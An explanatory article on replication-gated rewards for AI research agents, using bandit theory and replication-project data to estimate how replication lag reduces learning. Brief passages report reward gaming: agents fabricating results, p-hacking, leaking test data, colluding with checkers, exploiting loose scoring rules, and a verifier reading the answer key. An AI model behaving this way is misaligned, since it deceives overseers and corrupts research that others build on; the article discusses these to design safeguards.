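# Learning from delayed replication: bandit theory, replication lags and stale rewards

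## What is a replication-gated reward, and how does bandit theory describe it?

A replication-gated reward is a reward that a research agent earns for a claim only after an independent replication of that claim has succeeded. A research agent is an AI system that chooses research strategies and files claims, and a claim is one finding that the agent puts forward for checking. The replication's verdict is scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. This reward is hard to earn with a false result, but it is slow. A replication can take months, and a fast agent will have filed many more claims before it learns whether its early ones replicated. The theory of multi-armed bandits, which studies repeated choices among options with unknown rewards, offers a way to estimate how much the delay reduces the agent's total reward.

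### Why pay only for claims that replicate

To train an AI system by reinforcement, developers score its behaviour and adjust the system towards behaviour that scores well. Research as a whole has no obvious score. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes two natural substitutes, a score computed from existing benchmarks or a language model's judgement of the agent's work. Both arrive quickly but can be high when the agent's claim is false.

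Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, list ways an agent could exploit a market that pays for novel findings. It could overfit to the validation data, run analyses until one comes out positive, or let test data leak into training. They cite evidence that leading models fabricate experimental results, and point out that a false finding damages all later work that takes it as established.

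Tomašev and colleagues propose a remedy that comes close to a replication-gated reward. When a discovery starts to bring in revenue, an automatic contract locks part of the money in escrow. The market then offers a bounty to an independent laboratory to repeat the experiment, and the escrow pays out in full only if the laboratory gets the same finding. An agent and its checker could agree to pass a false result and split the proceeds, so the scheme would assign checkers at random and hide from them whose claim they are testing. The reward is money in a market rather than a training score, but part of it is still held back until the claim has been checked.

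According to Medical Xpress' *Money back guarantees for non-reproducible results?* (2016), a senior executive at the drug company Merck suggested a milder version of this idea for human science, in which academic institutions would refund payments for basic or preclinical results that prove irreproducible. Eric Topol, then director of the Scripps Translational Science Institute, replied in a BMJ editorial that there were better solutions. With a refund, the institution is paid first and returns the money if the result fails to replicate. This changes who carries the financial risk, but anyone hoping to learn from the outcome still has to wait just as long for the replication result.

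The gate therefore hurts a learning agent more by delaying information than by delaying the reward itself. In *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that feedback, rather than the capacity to generate ideas, is the central bottleneck in automated research. They argue that an agent with only a final score samples blindly instead of searching. They want each experiment to give an easily obtained signal of progress, and the final check to use evidence that the agent has had no chance to tune itself to.

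### Reproduction and replication

Why not use a faster check? Reproduction means obtaining the reported result again from the original data and code, and often takes little more than running a program. Replication means testing the same claim again with new data or new experimental runs. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) draws the line in the same place: replicability is consistency across studies of one question, "each of which has obtained its own data". (Tomašev and colleagues write of a laboratory that "reproduces" an experiment, but a laboratory that runs the experiment afresh is replicating it.)

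Reproduction can expose a bug or an invented number, but not a result that arose by chance. Suppose an agent runs 100 independent tests on data that contain no real effect, with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. It has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one significant result, and anyone who reruns its code on the same data will get that result too. On fresh data, the same test would come out significant only about one time in twenty.

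Benchmarks for AI agents now cover both kinds of check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, discusses CORE-Bench, which measures computational reproducibility, and PaperBench, which grades agents on replicating whole papers. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) sets 39 tasks from the social and behavioural sciences and withholds the new data, so the agent must find its own, as a human replicator would. Independent re-running can be too expensive to be routine, according to the survey, but a replication-gated reward requires someone to fund it.

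Scoring the outcome 0 or 1 is a simplification. The National Academies stress that replication can be a matter of degree, that one failure does not refute a claim, and that one success does not establish it. The success rate also depends heavily on the scoring rule. In a well-known attempt to replicate 100 psychology studies, 36% of the replications gave a statistically significant result. A reanalysis of the same project counted a replication as successful if the original effect was compatible with the replication's margin of error, which raised the figure to 77%. Whoever operates the gate therefore has to fix the rule before the agent files anything, and some rules are easy to exploit. If overlapping margins of error count as success, wider margins make success more likely, and the National Academies report a concern that researchers would run small, imprecise studies to take advantage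 of this. A research agent would have the same incentive and far more attempts in which to discover it.

### The bandit problem

Bandit theory takes its name from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces a row of machines with different, unknown odds and must repeatedly choose which arm to pull. The original motivation was medical. In 1933, Thompson had in mind a doctor choosing among treatments for the next patient, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) recount in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*.

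*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic bandit problem, in which an algorithm chooses among K arms over T rounds (T is called the horizon). In each round the algorithm picks one arm and observes a reward between 0 and 1 for that arm. It learns nothing about the other arms. It therefore has to balance exploration, trying arms to learn about them, against exploitation, choosing the arm that looks best so far.

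Applied to research, an arm is a strategy, by which is meant a repeatable way of choosing and testing claims. A round is one claim filed, and the reward is the verdict. Each strategy *a* has a success rate *p(a)*, the probability that a claim it produces will replicate. The gap of a strategy, Δ(*a*), is the best strategy's success rate minus its own. Regret is the reward lost compared with always using the best single strategy, and in expectation it comes to

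R(T) = sum over all strategies of Δ(*a*) × N(*a*),

where N(*a*) is the expected number of claims that the agent files with strategy *a*. Every claim filed with an inferior strategy costs the gap, whether or not that particular claim happens to replicate.

The formula applies to the stochastic setting, in which each strategy's rewards come from a distribution that does not change. In the adversarial setting, rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give the example of a rigged casino whose owner sets every machine's payout before each pull. Regret is still defined in this setting, as the shortfall from the single strategy that would have earned the most over the whole sequence. The setting is relevant to research even without a malicious opponent, since a strategy's success rate can drift as its easy claims run out or as replicators tighten their standards.

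Three algorithms serve as examples. An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm adds a margin to each strategy's observed success rate and picks the strategy with the highest sum. Each margin shrinks as that strategy's verdicts accumulate. Successive elimination rotates through the strategies and drops any whose whole confidence interval lies below another's. Exp3, designed for the adversarial setting, picks strategies at random, with probabilities that shift exponentially towards those that have earned high rewards. It corrects for getting more results from the strategies it picks more often.

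### Filing claims before the verdicts arrive

All three algorithms, in their textbook form, see the reward of one round before they choose in the next. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, drop that assumption. Translated into claims and verdicts, their protocol runs as follows in every round:

1. The agent chooses a strategy, using the verdicts that have arrived so far.
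2. It files one claim produced by that strategy. The claim earns its reward, but the agent does not see it.
3. The verdict on the claim falls due after a delay of *d* rounds, and the agent goes on filing in the meantime.
4. The agent receives all the verdicts due in this round, each with a timestamp that identifies the round in which it filed the claim.

The agent needs the timestamp to credit each verdict to the right strategy because delays can differ. Several verdicts may arrive together, and a recent claim's verdict may arrive before an older one's. Joulani and colleagues mostly assume that delays are random and independent of the agent's past choices, though in the stochastic setting they also let some arms have longer delays than others.

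A claim is outstanding from the time the agent files it until its verdict arrives. With a constant delay of *d* rounds, the number of outstanding claims rises for the first *d* rounds and then stays at *d*. Under step 2, a claim that will replicate counts in full from the round in which the agent files it, even if the verdict arrives after the horizon. Delay therefore reduces the agent's reward in this model only by leaving it to choose with old information.

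### Why the arm is a strategy, and what that leaves out

Each arm is a strategy for arriving at claims, rather than a single claim. An agent makes each claim once, so by the time the verdict arrives there is nothing left to exploit. Filing the same claim again would add nothing, and its success would not help predict the next claim's success unless the agent arrived at both in the same way. One strategy is "look for effects in public datasets and confirm the strongest on held-out data", and another is "take a published result and test whether it holds at ten times the scale". An agent can use either one hundreds of times and learn its success rate.

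Economists have defined the arms differently. *Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance* (2020) cites Weitzman's 1979 model, in which each arm is a distinct research project with a random reward. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also mention the Markovian bandit, in which working on a project changes its state. These models suit a funder deciding which of a few long projects to continue, but an agent that files thousands of short claims gains more from comparing methods.

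Under this framing, a trivial claim that replicates scores 1, the same as an important one, so an agent that minimises regret will settle on whichever strategy yields the claims most likely to replicate. Bandit theory allows any reward between 0 and 1, so one could multiply the verdict by a measure of the claim's novelty or importance. Tomašev and colleagues propose premiums for ideas that challenge consensus and later prove right. But they also observe that the impact of foundational work may take decades to show, and waiting for it would delay the reward far longer than any replication would. Relying on an early estimate of importance would bring back the corruptible judge that the gate was meant to replace.

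Claims also build on one another, but the basic stochastic model treats each verdict as an independent draw. Ten claims that rest on one faulty dataset will tend to fail together, so their ten verdicts carry little more information than one. An early claim may matter mostly because it makes later ones possible. A bandit cannot represent this, because its choices do not change which options are available afterwards.

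The set of strategies is also fixed. *Is cosmology just a plausibility argument?* (2009), an essay that uses the bandit as an analogy for scientific investigation, notes in a footnote that real levers change their payoffs and new levers appear, so a scientist's problem is much more general. Variants of the theory cover part of this. Slivkins describes "sleeping" arms, which are unavailable in some rounds, and "mortal" arms, which disappear for good. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Arriving Arms* (2026) lets new arms join, but one of its guarantees assumes that later arrivals do not enlarge an already visible gap by more than a constant factor, which a scientific breakthrough could do.

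Within these limits, the theorems hold for any rewards that meet their assumptions. Applying them to replication verdicts means supposing that real verdicts meet those assumptions, which no theorem guarantees.

### A running example

Suppose an agent has five strategies. Claims from the best one replicate 60% of the time and claims from the other four 40%, so the gap is 0.2. The agent files 200 claims a month for 60 months, for a total of T = 12,000, and each verdict arrives after nine months. Always using the best strategy would yield 7,200 successes on average. Choosing among the five at random would yield 5,280, a regret of 1,920. A learning algorithm should fall between these totals.

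The lag, L, is in calendar time, but bandit theory measures delay in rounds. The delay *d* is the number of claims filed per month times the lag in months, here 200 × 9 = 1,800 rounds. For a human laboratory that files four claims a year, the same nine-month lag is a delay of three rounds.

| | Research agent | Human laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | 200 a month | 4 a year |
| Lag (L) | 9 months | 9 months |
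| Delay (d) | 1,800 rounds | 3 rounds |
| Rounds in 60 months (T) | 12,000 | 20 |
| Delay as a share of T | 15% | 15% |

The laboratory files three claims before its first verdict and the agent files 1,800. If the agent's developers double its speed, the delay doubles to 3,600 rounds, even though replications take just as long as before. These counts can exaggerate the agent's disadvantage, because both spend the same 15% of the five years without a verdict, as the last row of the table shows. Once verdicts start to arrive, the agent gets 200 a month and the laboratory gets one a quarter. With 20 claims spread over five strategies, the laboratory could hardly tell 60% from 40% even if every verdict were instant.

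How much a delay of 1,800 increases regret depends on whether rewards are stochastic or adversarial. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the term that delay adds to regret grows with the horizon only when rewards are adversarial.

The example is invented. It assumes that replicators can keep up with 200 claims a month and that every verdict takes exactly nine months, but real lags vary and some replications never finish. Regret bounds also usually leave out constant factors, which can be large. Putting these numbers into a bound shows whether the regret added by delay is large or small compared with the regret from ordinary learning, but it doesn't predict how many successful claims a real agent would lose.

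## How long do replications take, and how often do they never finish?

The running example gave every claim a lag of exactly nine months and assumed that every verdict eventually arrives. In large replication projects, the lag depends mainly on what the checker has to do. Rerunning code on existing data often takes minutes or hours. Repeating laboratory experiments in cancer biology took nearly four years per paper on average, and the replicators left three quarters of their planned experiments unfinished.

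### Nearly four years per paper in cancer biology

Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, describe the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The team set out to replicate, with new experimental runs, 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published from 2010 to 2012. For each paper, the team had to get a protocol through peer review at the journal *eLife* before starting laboratory work, and then submit the results for a second review. The table gives Errington and colleagues' figures for the time papers spent in each phase. The last column gives the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

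| Phase | Papers entering | Mean (weeks) | Median (weeks) | Middle half (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the replication | 53 | 30 | 31 | 21–37 |
| Peer review of the protocol | 32 | 19 | 18 | 15–24 |
| Preparing the experiments | 29 | 12 | 3 | 0–11 |
| Running the experiments | 29 | 90 | 88 | 44–127 |
| Analysis and writing | 23 had completed experiments | 24 | 23 | 7–32 |
| Peer review of the results | 18 | 22 | 18 | 15–26 |
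| Whole process | | 197 | 181 | 102–257 |

Running the experiments took 90 weeks, a little under half of the total. Design, writing and the two rounds of peer review took another 95 weeks. If an AI system could do all of that instantly, preparing and running the experiments would still take 102 weeks, or about two years.

Each figure for the whole process is exactly the sum of the six figures above it. Means can be added like this if the same papers go through every phase, but medians and quartiles generally can't. The sum of the lower quartiles describes a paper that was quick in all six phases, and probably few papers were. The true interquartile range for total duration is therefore probably narrower than 102 to 257 weeks. Durations can also be very uneven within a single phase. Preparation took less than a week for many papers and far longer for a few, which is why its mean is four times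 its median.

These timings begin when the project selected a paper, so the wait from the original publication was longer. Counting by calendar year, the 17 replication reports that *eLife* accepted came out between five and ten years after the papers they tested, with a median of six. Part of that time passed before anyone had decided to attempt a replication. An agent whose reward depends on replication could avoid that part of the wait if checkers were ready when it filed its claim, so the time from selection to result is a better guide to the agent's lag.

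### Why most of the experiments never finished

The team planned 193 experiments but submitted protocols for only 97, so about half dropped out before any reviewer saw a protocol. It had 87 accepted, started 76 and completed 50, or 26% of the original plan.

Missing information caused much of this early loss. Errington and colleagues could not design a complete protocol for any of the 193 experiments from the published paper alone. They could not get the original data for 68% of the experiments, even after asking. For 32%, the original authors gave no help or did not reply. Materials were another obstacle. In one case the original authors agreed to share a plasmid (a ring of DNA used to alter cells), but the two institutions had still not settled the legal agreement after more than a year, so the replicators remade the plasmid themselves. The team also dropped some viable experiments early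 so that it could afford to finish others that were further along.

A research agent could avoid many of these losses by filing each claim with its data, code and full protocol. The stage after the replicators had a complete, reviewed protocol is therefore a better guide to the agent's prospects. The replicators finished 50 of the 76 experiments they started (66%). Two thirds of the 76 needed changes to the protocol, and the replicators could make those changes in full in only 41% of those cases.

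One of the abandoned experiments concerned glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The protocol required at least 80% of the cancer cells to show activity of an added gene before the main test could begin. The replicators tried new cells, new plasmids and changes that the original authors suggested, but never reached 80%, and they stopped as costs rose. They never tested the original claim that killing a certain type of tumour-derived cell makes tumours shrink.

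Errington and colleagues stress that an unfinished replication does not falsify the claim. A gate that scored it 0 would treat a lack of money or materials as evidence against the agent's strategy. But they add that failure to finish can raise some doubt about the claim if it seems the original method could not have worked either. Whether a verdict is missing may therefore be related to whether the claim is true, and a later section covers how that affects learning.

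### Replication rates and completion in the social sciences

The largest recent source of replication rates is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues reported its replication results in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences* (*Nature*, April 2026). They tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

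The team counted a replication as a success if it found a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. By that rule, 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%) replicated. Some papers contributed several claims, and when each paper counts equally the rate is 49.3%. Replications of another 24 claims found a significant result with the opposite pattern. Across 13 different rules for scoring success, the rate per paper ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

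The success rates in the running example, 60% and 40%, lie on either side of SCORE's overall rate. The gap of 0.2 between them may be larger than is realistic for two research strategies, since it is about as wide as the whole range of replication rates across SCORE's six disciplines, from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education. Differences of that size between disciplines could easily have arisen by chance. Strategies could differ more than disciplines do, because a strategy can include its own safeguards against false positives, but SCORE did not compare strategies.

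SCORE also lost most of its candidates before work began. Replication teams started on 198 of 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164, or 83% of those started, a better record than in cancer biology. But the teams took on papers that they had the skills and resources to replicate, so the 83% applies to claims already judged feasible to replicate. Teams finished 58 of 65 papers in psychology and 18 of 28 in sociology. Some replications went unfinished for reasons unrelated to the claim. One team's approved plan required recruiting participants in person in hotels, which closed for most of 2020 because of the pandemic.

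SCORE's dates don't show the lag for a single claim, because many teams worked in parallel, some started years after others, and early results had to wait for the joint analysis. The Center for Open Science's *The SCORE Project* (2019), a call for collaborators, planned to prepare, assign and conduct the replications and reproductions between April 2019 and April 2020. In February 2022 the programme was still recruiting researchers for replications with existing data, according to the blog post *score replications final call* (2022). The *Nature* paper came out seven years after the launch. The original plan shows only that the organisers expected a single replication to fit within a year. This makes the nine months of the running example a reasonable guess for studies of human participants, though it is based on what the organisers expected rather than on measured lags.

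Replicators do not always have to collect new data. For 66 of the 164 papers, SCORE's teams found an existing dataset that the original study had not used. About 51% of those papers replicated, compared with 48% of the papers for which teams collected new data. A gate could therefore save the time spent collecting data when a suitable independent dataset exists, with no sign in these figures that using one makes the test easier to pass.

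### What machines can now check quickly

Automation has made the most progress on reproduction, which is laborious by hand. Brodeur (2026) needed 375 co-authors to reproduce and stress-test 110 articles for *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research*, a paper from an Institute for Replication project.

In September 2026, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro ran a language model on 4,452 packages of data and code from five leading economics journals (*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*). Economists call these "replication packages", but rerunning them is reproduction. The workflow reruns the calculations, compares the results with the published numbers and tests how sensitive they are. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). A flag means that some number did not match, which is much weaker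 than showing that the main finding is wrong. More worrying, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100% in 963 of 1,908 articles. The workflow also found ways to speed up a calculation more than tenfold in 496 articles, which would make later checks faster.

In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) built a similar workflow for political science and applied it to a sample of 384 studies. The workflow fetches the materials, rebuilds the software environment, runs the code and matches the output to the published tables.

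These systems depend on authors having shared usable files. The New York Times (2026) reported that when the SCORE team had to write its own code, it got exactly the original results less than half the time. Automated checks can also fail to finish. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) covers papers that reuse the same natural experiments, which are real-world events that researchers treat like controlled trials. An agent first checks whether the necessary data are available. The share of papers that completed the pipeline ranged from zero for one natural experiment to 89% for another.

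A machine can carry out a true replication if new data already exist. Schwartz and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Muravyev, which used a language model to rebuild the main results of 1,328 finance articles and re-estimated 1,005 of them on data from after the original sample period. The computing may be quick, but those later data took years to accumulate. If a research agent bases a claim on all the data up to today, the checker must either wait for new data or use data that the agent has never been able to see.

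Checking can be very cheap when the claim is about software. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed one another's work for twelve weeks. Most of the experiments trained or probed language models with at most 14 billion parameters. The agents' journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. When its referees were unavailable, the agent acting as editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious flaw in each within 15 minutes, including a program that was meant to verify answers but looked them up in the answer key.

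Referees who read only the text were much less reliable. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Running code gave better evidence. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the study's headline conclusion. Yet other agents recomputed headline findings from saved output files, and every finding they tested came out as reported. This check is fast, but a study can pass it and still reach the wrong conclusion.

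### Replication in about an hour

Some machine learning experiments can be repeated within an hour. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* presents Replica, a set of 310 replication tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. In each task, an AI agent receives a paper with one results figure blacked out and has to produce that figure by running its own experiments. It has 60 minutes and one seventh of an H200, a data-centre chip. A second AI system then spends 10 minutes examining the code and results, and scores the attempt from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria.

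The researchers used these scores to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent that can call on a much larger coding model. Under the same scoring system, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of held-out tasks from AI for science. Newer models have since overtaken those two models. Faraday received its reward little more than an hour after starting each attempt, so it did not face the lags of months and years described above.

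Two features of Replica limit its use as a gate. First, an hour on part of one chip is too little for many of the original experiments, so the instructions call for the most faithful scaled-down version, and an effect that appears in a small model may disappear in a large one, or the reverse. Second, the scoring criteria include how closely the new figure matches the published one and how well the attempt supports the paper's claim. These criteria make sense for well-known papers, but a careful replication that exposed a false claim would lose marks on both. An agent trained on such scores has an incentive to confirm what it checks, and would need different training before it could give impartial verdicts.

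Outside computing, the speed of replication still depends on how long the experiment takes. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where verification costs almost nothing and is often immediate, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. In machine learning, a claim about a training run that lasts three months takes another three months to replicate at full scale.

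### When claims arrive faster than checkers can work

Even a quick check takes a long time if the queue for it is long. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes groups of agents that within weeks produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers running them estimated that a full review would take months. None of this work needed a laboratory, so the delay came entirely from human review.

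The research agent in the running example would file claims faster than any existing replication programme could test them. SCORE, with hundreds of contributors, completed 296 replication attempts in all, and the agent files that many claims in about six weeks.

Suppose that replicators can finish 100 claims a month while the agent files 200. The backlog grows by 100 claims a month and reaches 6,000 after five years. If replicators take claims in order, a claim filed at that point waits another five years before anyone starts on it. Shortening each replication helps only if replicators then finish more of them per month. An operator could instead have them check a random half of the claims. The lag would then stay at nine months, but the agent would get verdicts on only half of its claims.

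### Three lag profiles

The evidence suggests three rough profiles for the running example, with its 12,000 claims over 60 months.

| | Hours | Months | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of check | Rerunning code, small training runs | Studies of human participants | Laboratory biology |
| Lag (L) | 70 minutes | 9 months | 45 months |
| Delay (d) | 0 rounds | 1,800 rounds | About 9,100 rounds |
| Started replications that finish | 100% (assumed) | 83% | 66% |
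| Verdicts received by month 60 | Almost 12,000 | About 8,400 | About 1,900 |

The 70 minutes is the sum of Replica's time limits for the attempt and the scoring. At 200 claims a month the agent files one about every three and a half hours, so each verdict arrives before the next claim. The nine months is the assumption discussed above, and the 45 months is the cancer biology mean of 197 weeks. The completion rates come from SCORE and from the cancer experiments that replicators started. The last row assumes that checkers start on every claim as soon as the agent files it, which no existing programme could do for the two slower profiles.

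With a lag of 45 months, the agent files three quarters of its claims before it receives its first verdict. If the replicators could skip everything except preparing and running the experiments, the lag would fall to about 23 months and the delay to about 4,700 rounds. An agent whose strategies fall under different profiles would get verdicts on its code-based claims years before its laboratory claims, and would have to choose between the two kinds of work before the laboratory verdicts arrived.

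## How much learning does a lag cost if each strategy's success rate stays the same?

If success rates never change, a replication lag makes a well-designed agent lose about as many successes as it would by choosing blindly for the length of the lag. This loss occurs only once, so in the running example it stays at about 288 successes however long the project goes on. An algorithm poorly suited to delay can lose five times as many with the same lag.

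### Choosing before the first verdict

The agent in the running example files 1,800 claims before it receives any verdict. If it knows nothing in advance about its five strategies, it has a one in five chance of picking the best. The best strategy has a gap of zero and the other four each have a gap of 0.2, so the expected loss per claim is (0 + 4 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.16 successes. Over 1,800 claims, the expected loss is 1,800 × 0.16 = 288 successes.

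No algorithm can do better on average without prior information. Filing all 1,800 claims with one strategy loses either 0 or 360, and spreading them evenly loses 288 for certain, but the expected loss is 288 either way. An agent that already knew how often similar methods had replicated could do better.

Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) turn this observation into a lower bound in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*. The bound applies to any algorithm that guarantees low regret on every problem, and to any set of gaps no larger than 0.25. For at least one way of assigning those gaps to the strategies, the delay adds at least half of *d* times the average gap to the ordinary regret from learning.

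### Why the delay adds to regret and does not multiply it

The research agent keeps filing claims while it waits for verdicts, so after the first nine months verdicts arrive as fast as they would without a lag. Each verdict is about a claim filed nine months earlier, but if success rates are fixed, it is as informative as a verdict on a new claim. An agent that waited for each verdict before filing its next claim would learn the outcome of only six claims in five years.

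Joulani and colleagues prove a bound for a delayed version of UCB, which calculates each strategy's score from the verdicts that have arrived so far:

R(T) ≤ sum over inferior strategies of [8 ln T / Δ(*a*) + 3.5 Δ(*a*)] + sum over all strategies of Δ(*a*) × G(*a*).

Here G(*a*) is the expected value of the largest number of claims from strategy *a* that are outstanding at any one time. The first sum is essentially the bound for UCB without delay, and the second is the cost of delay. The proof counts the claims that the agent files with an inferior strategy:

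1. Once the agent has 8 ln T / Δ(*a*)² verdicts on the strategy, its score is almost certain to stay below the best strategy's. In the running example this takes 1,879 verdicts.
2. When the agent reaches that number, it may have other claims from the same strategy outstanding, but on average no more than G(*a*).
3. The agent therefore files at most about 8 ln T / Δ(*a*)² + G(*a*) claims with the strategy. Each costs Δ(*a*), and multiplying gives the bound.

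This count includes the outstanding claims only once, when the agent gives up on the strategy, so the delay adds a term to the regret without changing the first sum.

Joulani and colleagues get the same additive increase in regret for any bandit algorithm designed for immediate feedback. The agent keeps a queue of unused verdicts for each strategy. When the algorithm picks a strategy, the agent gives it the next verdict in that strategy's queue. If the queue is empty, the agent files claims with that strategy until a verdict on it arrives. The algorithm therefore receives a verdict on each choice before making the next. This works because all verdicts on a strategy are independent draws with the same success rate, so they are interchangeable.

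### How UCB can lose five times as much

The bound adds up the maximum number of outstanding claims for each strategy. All 1,800 of the agent's outstanding claims could belong to one strategy this year and to another the next, so each strategy's maximum can be 1,800. For the four inferior strategies, the delay term can therefore reach 4 × 0.2 × 1,800 = 1,440.

Lancewicki and colleagues prove that UCB can really lose on the order of K × *d*, where K is the number of strategies. A strategy's score cannot change until a new verdict on it arrives, so a favourite can keep its place for a whole lag. Suppose the agent in the running example uses their version of UCB and breaks ties by taking the first strategy on its list:

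1. It files one claim with each strategy. All the scores are still tied, so it files the rest of its first 1,800 claims with strategy 1.
2. The first verdicts arrive, one for each strategy, followed by a steady stream of verdicts on strategy 1. The margin in that strategy's score shrinks, and the score drops below all the others.
3. The agent switches to whichever other strategy has the highest score, say strategy 2. It has one verdict on strategy 2 and won't get another for 1,800 claims. Until then the score stays where it is, and the agent goes on filing with strategy 2.
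4. When the second verdict comes, the score falls even if the verdict is a success, because the margin shrinks by more than a success can add. The agent moves on to the next strategy and files another 1,800 claims.

By the time the agent has worked through the list, it has filed about 9,000 claims, about 7,200 of them using inferior strategies, and lost about 1,440 successes. Breaking ties at random should prevent most of this loss in the running example. The agent would then spread its first 1,800 claims over all five strategies, and from the tenth month it would receive a result for each strategy every few claims.

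### Why successive elimination loses less

Because successive elimination rotates, it always has claims from every surviving strategy on the way to a verdict. To collect *m* verdicts on each of K strategies, it needs to file about K × *m* + *d* claims. According to Lancewicki and colleagues, UCB can need K × (*m* + *d*). Their proof that the delay costs successive elimination only on the order of *d* runs roughly as follows:

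1. With high probability, every strategy's true success rate lies inside its confidence interval throughout. The agent then never drops the best strategy.
2. An inferior strategy survives only while its interval overlaps the best strategy's. The overlap ends after a number of verdicts proportional to ln T / Δ(*a*)², as it would without delay.
3. At that moment the agent has *d* claims outstanding, divided equally among the strategies still in the rotation. If all K are still in, the strategy that it drops accounts for *d*/K of them.
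4. The next strategy to go accounts for at most *d*/(K − 1), and so on down to *d*/2 for the last. These shares add up to no more than *d* × ln K.

In the running example, the four inferior strategies are equally bad, so they should drop out at about the same time. Each would have 360 claims outstanding, so the loss would be 4 × 360 × 0.2 = 288, the same as in the blind period. If chance spaced the eliminations more than nine months apart, the outstanding claims would number 360, 450, 600 and 900, and the loss would be 462, still less than a third of UCB's 1,440.

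A more careful proof removes the factor ln K. The algorithm in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* reduces the delay term further, to the order of *d* times the average gap, which matches the lower bound.

Simulations match the theory about the effect of long delays. Lancewicki and colleagues ran UCB and successive elimination for 20,000 rounds on 20 strategies, with success rates drawn at random between 25% and 75%. UCB lost less when there was no delay, but successive elimination lost less once the delay passed around 200 rounds.

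Wu and Wager (2022), in *Thompson Sampling with Unrestricted Delays*, repeated the test at a delay of 250 and added a third method, Thompson sampling. This method picks each strategy with the probability that it is the best, given the verdicts so far. It therefore spreads its claims evenly until verdicts arrive, then shifts gradually towards the strategies that do well. Thompson sampling lost much less than the other two methods, although this version of UCB broke ties at random.

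Thompson sampling also did best when each strategy's claims had to wait in a queue, which is closer to the situation of replicators with a backlog. No theorem covers that case, and the delay term in Wu and Wager's bound grows in proportion to the number of strategies, as it does for UCB. The evidence for Thompson sampling under delay is therefore mostly experimental. A delay of 250 rounds is also only about 1% of 20,000, compared with 15% in the running example.

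### Many strategies with features in common

A real agent might have hundreds of strategies that differ in a few features, such as the field, the sample size or the use of held-out data. The linear bandit models this case by treating each strategy's success rate as a weighted sum of its features, so a verdict on one strategy is also evidence about the others.

In *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026) call the effect of delay in the ordinary bandit "now well understood" and extend the additive result to the linear bandit. If delays do not depend on outcomes, the delay term is on the order of the longest mean delay of any strategy, regardless of the number of features. The best earlier bound multiplied the mean delay by the number of features to the power of 1.5, which is about 32 for ten features.

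Schlisselberg and colleagues' algorithm, like successive elimination, drops strategies. The most efficient sampling plans for linear bandits use some strategies very rarely, which does no harm when feedback is immediate. When feedback is delayed, however, the agent could wait a long time for enough verdicts on a rarely used strategy. The researchers therefore set a minimum frequency for every strategy and show that this makes the estimates only slightly less precise.

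### What the lag costs in the running example

The table shows the main terms for 12,000 claims. The first is the sum of ln T / Δ(*a*) over the four inferior strategies, which is the usual measure of the regret from learning without delay.

| Source of loss | Successes lost |
|---|---|
| Learning without delay | 188 |
| Nine-month delay, claims spread evenly | 288 |
| Nine-month delay, UCB's delay term | 1,440 |
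| Choosing at random for all 60 months | 1,920 |

These figures leave out the theorems' constants. With them, the bound for delayed UCB is 2,946, which is more than the agent would lose by choosing at random, so the bound is not useful for this example. Still, the first row is not too optimistic. Joulani and colleagues also adapt KL-UCB, a variant of UCB suited to rewards of 0 and 1, and the leading term in its bound is only about 93.

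A direct calculation for successive elimination gives a better estimate of the loss. The algorithm drops a strategy when its observed success rate is more than two margins below another's. In their simulations, Lancewicki and colleagues used a margin of √(2/n), where n is the number of verdicts on the strategy, so two margins equal 0.2 when n is 200. If the observed rates match the true ones, an agent with immediate feedback drops all four inferior strategies after 1,000 claims and loses 160 successes. With the nine-month lag, it drops them after 2,800 claims and loses 448 successes, which is 288 more.

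With the wider margin used in the proof, √(2 ln T / n), the agent needs 1,879 verdicts on each strategy. It would lose 1,503 successes without the lag and 1,791 with it. The lag again adds 288 lost successes, but the wider margin adds more than 1,300. Developers could therefore gain more by choosing the margin well than by eliminating the lag, though the theorem does not cover the narrower margin.

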